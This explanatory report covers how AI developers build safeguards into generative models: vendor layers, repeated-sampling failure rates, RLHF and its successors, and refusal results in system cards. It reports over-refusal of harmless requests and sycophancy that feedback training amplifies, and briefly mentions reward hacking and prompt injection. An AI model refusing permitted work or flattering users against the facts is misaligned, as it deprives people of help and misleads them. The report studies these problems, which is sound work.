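# Safety practices in building generative AI: feedback training, grounding and application design, and how reliable they are as safeguards

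## What counts as safety practice, and how its reliability is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Products that write text run on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text. According to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), a manual for developers who build on the company's Llama models, the model's first stage of training only teaches it the statistical patterns of the text and how to predict the next word. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

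The prompt is the text that goes into a model. A user typing into a chat window writes only part of it. The developer's program usually puts standing instructions, called the system message, before the user's text, may add documents or earlier parts of the conversation, and sends it all to the model. The application is everything around that exchange: the interface, the code that assembles the prompt, the filters, the tools the model can call, and the rules about who may log in.

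The same model poses different risks in different applications. In its safety guidance for developers who use its Gemini models, Google compares a haiku generator with a tool that summarises legal documents for law firms. Errors in the legal tool would do more damage, but the haiku generator may attract a wider public, including more people who try to break it.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from causing a specified harm. The large AI companies all publish advice on which safeguards a developer should use.

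### What the vendors recommend

Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* groups the available measures into four layers, and most of the other companies' advice also fits into these layers.

The model layer covers the choice of model and its training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people tend to prefer. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a more recent training module, advises that if the job is only to sort short texts into categories, a simpler model may do it with less risk of harmful output.

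The safety system layer consists of filters, which are separate classifiers that check both the prompt and the model's answer. Microsoft's filters grade text on four levels of severity, and the default setting blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content from the medium level up. In this older documentation, three other checks were off unless developers switched them on: one for attacks on the model's instructions, one for copyrighted material, and one for answers that the supplied sources do not support.

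The metaprompt and grounding layer covers what goes into the prompt. "Metaprompt" is an older word for the system message, and Microsoft now calls the layer "system message and grounding". Grounding means giving a model source material along with the question and requiring it to base its answer on that material. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt.

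Microsoft's user experience layer includes reminders to check an answer before using it, a notice that the user is dealing with a machine, citations, limits on the length of inputs and outputs, prewritten replies to awkward questions, and restrictions on automatic posting to social media.

According to Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, the model and the safety system usually come with the platform, while the other two layers depend on the application's purpose. A developer who rents a model therefore gets about half the scheme and has to build the rest, and two applications on the same model can fail at very different rates.

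OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, Google's guidance and Meta's guide overlap with this scheme unevenly:

| Measure | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs or outputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Careful wording of prompts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing before release | yes | yes, adversarial | yes, including adversarial | yes, including adversarial |
| Some human checking of outputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
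| Training or tuning the model | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grounding in retrieved sources | yes | no | yes | search as a tool only |
| A way for users to report problems | no | yes | yes | yes |

Human checking can happen before or after outputs are used. OpenAI wants a person to review outputs before use wherever possible, and says the reviewer needs access to the original material, such as the notes behind a summary. Meta places more of the checking after use, in manual review of user reports and sampled outputs.

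OpenAI's list has no item on training or retrieval, probably because its readers are customers who pay to use a finished model. The closest it comes to grounding is suggesting that developers return existing text where possible, for example by sending a customer to the best-matching support article instead of generating a new answer. OpenAI puts the most emphasis on identifying users. It recommends registration and login, mentions credit cards and identity cards as stronger checks, and asks developers to attach a scrambled user identifier to each request so that it can trace abuse to one person. Google's recommendations are lighter, with a unique ID for each user and a cap on the number of queries.

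Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* covers training methods in more depth than the other guides because its readers can retrain the model themselves. The edition for Llama 4 also has advice on agents, which are models that take actions through tools such as a browser or email.

The advice mostly lacks numbers, so a developer could follow all of it and still not know how often the product fails. OpenAI claims only that its moderation service "can help reduce the frequency of unsafe content". Google warns developers that "you can never guarantee perfection", and Meta expects that some people will get around even well-tested safeguards. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends combining several guardrails, since none prevents every risk. This approach is generally called defence in depth.

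### Three different problems

Part of the difficulty is that developers first took up these practices to solve different problems.

Training on feedback began as a way to get models to follow instructions and match people's preferences, which base models do badly. Meta still presents RLHF as a means of aligning outputs with "user expectations and values". The same method can train a model to refuse harmful requests by treating refusal as another preference.

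Grounding gives a model information beyond its training data. Microsoft recommends retrieval because it improves "freshness, accuracy, and relevancy", all of which concern the quality of information.

Application design borrows from two older fields, software security and content moderation. In prompt injection, text in a user's input or in outside material makes a model follow instructions its developer did not authorise. Google likens this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a companion page on designing for safety, Google compares the policies a generative application needs to the content policies of YouTube and Google Play.

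So a practice can do its original job well and contribute little to another. Retrieval that keeps answers up to date does not stop a user from getting help with fraud. A filter for violent language will pass a polite but wrong statement about a drug dose. Anyone who claims that a practice "improves safety" needs to name the harm and explain how it was measured.

### Four measures

The failure rate in ordinary use is the share of answers to normal requests that have a specified fault, such as a false statement. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that get past a safeguard, for a stated number of tries. The two rates have different denominators. A 5% failure rate in ordinary use means that one in twenty normal requests gets a faulty answer. Working out how often a 5% attack success rate would lead to failures across all customers also requires an estimate of how many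 of them are attackers.

Over-refusal is declining or blocking a harmless request. Meta gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates when the developer has a policy against helping with scams. Refusing is the most cautious response but the least useful, and the same caution may block a user who wants to know how to avoid identity theft. Meta argues that any judgement about whether a text breaks the rules carries some risk of error, so a developer who tunes the system to stop more harmful requests will also stop more harmless ones. Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, but at any given level of classifier quality, reducing one increases the other. An attack success rate on its own is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of quality, because a filter that blocks everything scores a perfect 0%.

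The last measure is failure over repeated tries. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Let *p* be the chance of failure on one try. If tries are independent, the chance of getting through *k* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure is a little under 10% in 10 tries, about 63% in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100), and nearly 100% in 1,000 tries. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 tries, the developer would need a failure rate of roughly one in 10,000 per try.

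The same arithmetic shows how little a short test can establish. A prompt that fails one time in five will pass a three-try test about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even after 100 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Real tries are not independent, mainly because some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests on average. If every prompt carries the same 1% risk, repeating one prompt 100 times gives the 63% above. If instead one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times gives only a 1% chance of failure, because every try has the same result as the first. Sending 100 different prompts, chosen at random, gives 63% in both cases. The formula with an average *p* therefore suits many people sending different prompts,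 but it overstates the risk from one person repeating the same prompt.

Attackers vary their attempts. Someone who rewrites a request after each refusal learns from every try and may do much better than the formula predicts. But a service that suspends repeat offenders limits how many tries they get.

### What repeated sampling finds

Most safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, use one or a handful of answers per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested what such small samples miss. The study tested four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It used 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons. The shallow test followed normal benchmark practice, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, which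 minimizes randomness in word choice. The deep test used the same setting but drew 100 answers per prompt. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers.

On the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978, which makes them look equally good and close to perfect. But over 100 answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5%.

Some of that contrast comes from the scoring. The shallow test gives half marks to an answer that hedges or partly complies without clearly refusing, while the deep test counts the same answer as a complete failure. Such answers account for 14.1 percentage points of Gemma's 19.5% failure rate. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish. Outright harmful answers came to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Marking the deep test on the shallow test's scale gives roughly 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B,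 so a gap remains, and its cause is unclear. Extra tries shouldn't explain it, because they make an average more precise without pushing it in one direction.

Broadwater also converts the rates into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. Those figures are not failure rates in ordinary use, because they would hold only for a service whose users all send requests like the ones in the benchmark, most of which a model ought to refuse. Broadwater treats the independence of repeated answers as an approximation and notes that shared server conditions or rate limits could make the answers resemble one another.

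In the shorter conference version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater makes a stronger claim, that measured failure rates rise as the number of samples grows, and that shallow tests therefore underestimate the risk. A much larger follow-up does not bear this out. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts through Qwen and Gemma, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each:

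| | Qwen, 5 tries | Qwen, 150 tries | Gemma, 5 tries | Gemma, 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The average hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one observed failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not failed in five tries, 790 led to a failure in the longer run. So testing enough prompts a few times each can estimate how often a model fails but miss many of the prompts on which it can fail. A developer who uses such a test to certify particular prompts as safe will be wrong about a fair number of them.

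The simple formula also fits these results poorly. If every prompt had the same 7.54% failure rate, virtually all of them would have failed at least once in 150 tries, but only about 27% did. Failures are concentrated in certain prompts, and it is partly predictable which ones. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-try results and used it to rank the apparently clean prompts by risk. The riskiest tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. A tester with a limited budget can use this ranking to decide which prompts deserve more tries.

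Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the automated judge. One author marked 200 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, a prompt that always gets safe answers has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 tries.

The absolute rates are even less reliable than the pattern. Gemma failed 19.5% of the time in the first study and 0.63% in the second, although both used prompts from the same benchmark and a judge from the same model family. The second study appears to have used a short system message telling the model to refuse harmful requests, which could explain much of the difference. On a separate set of 313 prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater found that Qwen failed within five tries on 36 prompts without that message and on 4 with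 it. All of these models are small or have been superseded, so none of the percentages should be used as the failure rate of a current flagship model.

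## How training on feedback shapes a model's behaviour

A base model learns from text that includes both polite refusals and instructions for making weapons, and it can continue a prompt with either. Training on feedback changes how likely the model is to produce each.

The standard method, RLHF, became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*.

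### From example answers to a reward model

The process starts with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, some of which came from customers, and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. Training then works as it did for the base model, except that the text consists of requests followed by good answers. After this stage, the model usually answers questions.

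Writing examples is slow, and an example shows a good answer but not what to avoid. So people next compare answers the model has written. For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, which means there is no single correct order to learn. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the formula and the mathematics that follows from it. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

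P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The reward model is a second language model that produces a score instead of text. The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first response to the second. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

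The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a high score means that raters would probably choose this answer over the alternatives. It doesn't show that the answer is safe, because raters still choose one answer when both in a pair are harmful.

The scores also combine all the raters' judgements, so a 73% majority produces a lead of about one point whether every rater is slightly unsure or a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority.

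### Optimising against the reward

In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small adjustments.

If the algorithm pursued the score alone, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly, because no rater ever compared anything like it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the model π that maximises

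E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base is the same probability for the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the answers that the model in training gives. Despite the label "base", the starting model is usually the one that has already been trained on example answers.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over the answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If training eliminates half of the starting model's answers (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. It becomes very large when the new model often writes things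 that the starting model would almost never have written.

The number β sets how strongly training optimises for reward. A larger β shrinks the KL penalty, so the model can move further from its starting point. Many papers, including the InstructGPT paper, instead multiply the KL term by β, so a larger β there means weaker optimisation.

The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

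Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Written in terms of π*, the objective is (1/β) · (log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this result, since a finite network cannot set the probability of every answer separately.

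For example, if every refusal of a particular harmful request scores two points more than every answer that complies, then under the formula the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of e^(2β). This factor is about 7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 2.

| Refusal rate before optimisation | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% |

Optimisation multiplies the probabilities a model already gives to possible answers, so it can do little to increase refusals if the model almost never refuses at the start. This is a good reason to include refusals among the example answers.

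Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, including unwanted ones such as needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). If the behaviour starts with probability p, the change in that probability is proportional to p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between the average of e^(βr) for answers with the behaviour and the average for answers without it, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation. Because e^(βr) grows exponentially with the score, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average when β is large. Strong optimisation can therefore make a kind of answer more common even if it scores badly on average and weak optimisation made it rarer.

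A developer can also use the reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N answers and the application returns the one the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues show that this multiplies an answer's starting probability by N · q^(N−1), where q is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, the best answers become up to 16 times as likely, while an answer of median quality falls to about one two-thousandth of its starting probability. The drawback is that the model has to write 16 answers to deliver one.

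### How refusals get into the reward

Nothing in the mathematics mentions safety. Refusals score well only if raters chose them, and raters mostly choose what their instructions ask for.

OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they compared answers for training. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first. As one would expect from that training, the models mostly follow a user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When the prompt asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 models of the same size.

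Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained the reward model to prefer the less harmful one. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

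Reward models that learned mainly from one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%. A score below that means the model ranked answers the wrong way round. This happened because, when someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. Reward models trained on both kinds of data did well on both tests.

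However, mixing the data does not settle when a model should refuse. In a later paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that their earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. A rater comparing two answers to a harmful question can safely choose the evasive one. The comparison records only which answer the rater chose, so the reward model has to infer which features of the prompt made evasion a good choice.

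A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can easily refuse harmless ones too. Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure this error, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Some ask how to "kill" a process in the programming language Python. Meta's Llama 2, running with the system message that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. Removing the system message cut that rate by more than half, so it caused much of the problem, but the many refusals that remained must have come from training. Röttger and colleagues think the model relied too heavily on individual words.

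### Removing the separate reward model

Later methods each change a different part of the recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on the formula for the optimum. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + log Z(x)]

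Z(x) is infeasible to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The developer can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the formula and adjust the model directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model.

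Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler than proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In one of the original experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Those results measure summary quality, and DPO has no particular advantage for safety. If the comparisons favour needless refusals, the model learns to refuse needlessly. Basic DPO also uses a fixed set of answers, so nobody corrects new mistakes the model starts to make during training.

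### Replacing raters with written principles

In Constitutional AI, an AI model replaces people in comparing responses for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which also described the evasive assistant.

In the first stage, a model responds to a harmful prompt, criticises its response using a written principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.

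In the second stage, a model reads two answers to a harmful prompt along with one of 16 principles, and its probabilities for choosing each answer become the training label. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these harmlessness comparisons with 135,000 helpfulness comparisons from people. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and optimised a model to score highly on it, as in ordinary RLHF.

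Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than earlier RLHF models that were about as helpful. It was also less evasive, which may be partly because the researchers now told crowdworkers to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were harmless.

With Constitutional AI, a developer can change the policy by editing a few sentences and generating new labels, instead of instructing a new group of raters. But short principles leave a lot undecided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges and training data to precedent. A statute's meaning becomes clearer as courts apply it to varied cases, and Caputo argues that training a model on rules and examples raises the same problems of interpretation. In Constitutional AI, a model does most of that interpreting. For example, a principle against harmful answers doesn't specify how much a person should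 be able to learn about drug doses, so the labels depend on how the labelling model interprets it.

Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers regulating the future don't know all the facts and haven't fully decided their own aims. A company writing a safety policy has both problems. Replacing raters with principles makes the policy consistent and easy to inspect, but someone still has to notice the cases it handles badly.

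### Breaking the policy into small rules

OpenAI also had trouble with human comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar, Heidecke and colleagues (2024) mention that for requests about self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. The raters had filled a gap in their instructions with their own assumptions, and correcting the mistake would have meant collecting data again.

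They split the policy into narrow statements that are true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, whether it sounds judgemental and whether it complies with the request. Rules then describe the ideal combination for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime should get a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture, a message about self-harm should get a sympathetic response, and a harmless question should get an answer. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates gives a score that is added to the usual reward for helpfulness during training.

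This approach scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines refusing when the model should and complying when it should, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback on safety. Responses are easier to grade reliably against small rules than against a broad principle. Small rules suit behaviour that a developer can describe in advance, such as the style of a refusal, but are less useful when the right answer depends on subtle judgement.

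### Reasoning about the policy

The methods described so far train the model only on examples or scores, from which it must infer the policy. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI applied to its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the policy itself. Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *Deliberative Alignment*.

Researchers first give a model a request with the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it write out its reasoning and then an answer. A second model with access to the policy grades the results, and only good ones go into the training set. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Since the reasoning still refers to the policy, the model has to learn what the policy says to reproduce the reasoning. A further stage of reinforcement learning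 rewards answers that comply with the policy. In that stage the researchers give the grader the answer but not the reasoning, to avoid encouraging reasoning that merely looks good.

Guan and colleagues found that o1, a model trained this way, resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. This is plausible because a model that can reason about what a request would achieve doesn't need to judge it by alarming words. OpenAI still trains its reasoning models to apply its policies, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says reasoning helps them follow specific guidelines. Developers use related training to teach a model which source's instructions take priority when instructions conflict.

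### Partial answers instead of refusals

Traditional refusal training treats a request as acceptable or unacceptable and teaches the model to comply or decline accordingly. This works badly when the answer has both good and bad uses. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a legitimate display or an attack, and the model usually cannot tell which.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models based on the harm in their answers instead of the intent behind the request. One grader scores an answer's safety, another scores its helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward. A model that has to withhold the dangerous part can still get a reward by explaining general principles, pointing to safety rules or suggesting a legitimate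 alternative. A system that rewards all refusals equally gives the model no incentive to offer this help.

The approach also limits the damage when the model misjudges a request, since a user with bad intentions gets general information instead of complete instructions. But grading these answers is harder than recognising a refusal. It takes expertise to decide whether three paragraphs of general chemistry would help someone build a bomb, and several innocuous answers might be dangerous in combination.

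Safe completion also changes what developers need to measure, because a model that gives harmless partial answers to dangerous requests has a lower refusal rate without being less safe. OpenAI now reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases where the model's answer and actions do not break OpenAI's policies.

### What early training achieved

The InstructGPT results were strongest on usefulness. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

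The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. This pattern makes sense given that the raters had put helpfulness first.

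Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. After feedback training, their smaller models did somewhat worse on standard tests, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters generally did better than before. Training for harmlessness therefore did not have to make a large enough model less capable overall. The researchers also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Doubling the gain in reward would thus require about four times the divergence.

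### Refusals in current models

Developers now publish refusal results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Scores on plain harmful requests, which use no tricks to get around the training, became very high during 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of such requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, which means the failure rate fell by more than half. It reported a rate of 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5.

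Over-refusal, however, did not fall. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mistakes were concentrated in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. These rates are low, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If they outnumber harmful requests by 100 to one on such topics, Opus 4.5 would, at its measured rates, needlessly refuse about 100 requests for every harmful answer it gives.

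Tests stop being informative when scores are this close to the maximum. Anthropic added harder, experimental requests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI made a similar change after its older tests had become "relatively saturated". Its Production Benchmarks represent difficult conversations from actual use, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well, so OpenAI warns that the error rates do not reflect average traffic.

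GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the text-based safety tests. OpenAI also describes a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra handled either harmful or harmless requests better without handling the other kind worse. Astra refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer unnecessary or judgemental caveats. OpenAI ran these tests without filters or other outside safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

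However, these results do not isolate the effect of feedback training. OpenAI also changed the mix of text in Astra's initial training, and a more capable model may understand requests better. The choice of test cases could also favour Astra, because earlier models' failures shaped the benchmark. Answers vary at random, so an older model will have failed some of those cases by chance. A new model given the same prompts will tend to look better even if it is no safer. How much this matters depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose failures shaped the benchmark.

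Training can also make one model stricter with some users than with others. Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. It also has stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. This can reduce needless refusals for everyone else if the application identifies the right users.

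Anthropic's results in 2026 were more mixed. It reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, although its answers in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than they should have been. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, also rarely refused harmless requests. But according to its *System Card* (2026), its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall rate can hide these changes, which matter more to developers whose products deal with one of these subjects.

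These are all the developers' own tests. Each company writes the policy, selects the prompts and decides how to grade the answers, so a score of 99% means the model nearly always did what its developer wanted on requests the developer chose. Comparing scores between companies is close to meaningless. OpenAI also cautions against comparing its latest results with those in its older system cards, because policies, graders and test sets change.

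The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is most visible in computer security, where the same work can serve an attacker or a defender. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, assisted with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but also refused malicious requests least often.

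## Where training on feedback fails as a safeguard

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request on its developer's tests can still fail people in other ways. The reward only approximates what people want, and optimisation increases whatever behaviour the reward favours, including flattery and cheating. Further training can also weaken refusals, and the model may not refuse harmful requests that look unlike those in its training data.

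### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy often becomes more common during feedback training, which is meant to improve behaviour. If agreeing with the user scores higher than correcting them, training reinforces agreement even when the user is wrong, through the same process that reinforces refusals.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correction scores 0.5. Under the formula for the optimum, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), where β is the strength of optimisation. The second row of this table uses the same scores but starts from a model that rarely agrees:

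| Agreement before training | After, with β = 2 | After, with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point lead means raters choose the agreeing answer only about 62% of the time, so even a mild preference can become a strong tendency in the model. The rise is smaller in the second row, and Shapira and colleagues point out that it nearly vanishes when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

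Any lead that agreeing answers have over corrections in a reward model's scores comes only from raters' comparisons between the two. Its direction depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, and log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided results. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose the agreeing answer slightly more than half the time. Agreeing answers still get a slightly lower average score than corrections. A developer therefore can't tell which kind of answer a reward model scores higher on average just by counting how often raters chose the agreeing one.

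Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Anthropic collected its early helpfulness data this way, and chat products with a thumbs-up button collect ratings this way too.

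Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

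The reward's lean towards agreement also predicted behaviour. When the researchers sampled N answers from another model and picked the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling), sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The 30–40% is the share of prompts on which the reward is higher for the agreeing answers, not the share of answers that are sycophantic. It may also be inaccurate because the researchers used different instructions to get the two sets of answers from the model, and the agreeing answers may have scored well partly for their encouraging tone.

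In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to a correct answer when the user disagrees, before and after a full course of reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a sycophancy rate of 34% before training and 68% after. Its helpfulness score also rose, from 45 to 79, so training less is an unattractive remedy.

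Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted one. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the trained model as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the lead and holds agreement at 30%, so the starting model's sycophancy remains.

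The penalty requires a way to detect agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer accepts the premise of a loaded question without comment. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. Working out a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical at scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts, but this guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average. They prove that their correction is the smallest one that works in theory, and leave its practical benefit over cruder penalties for later research.

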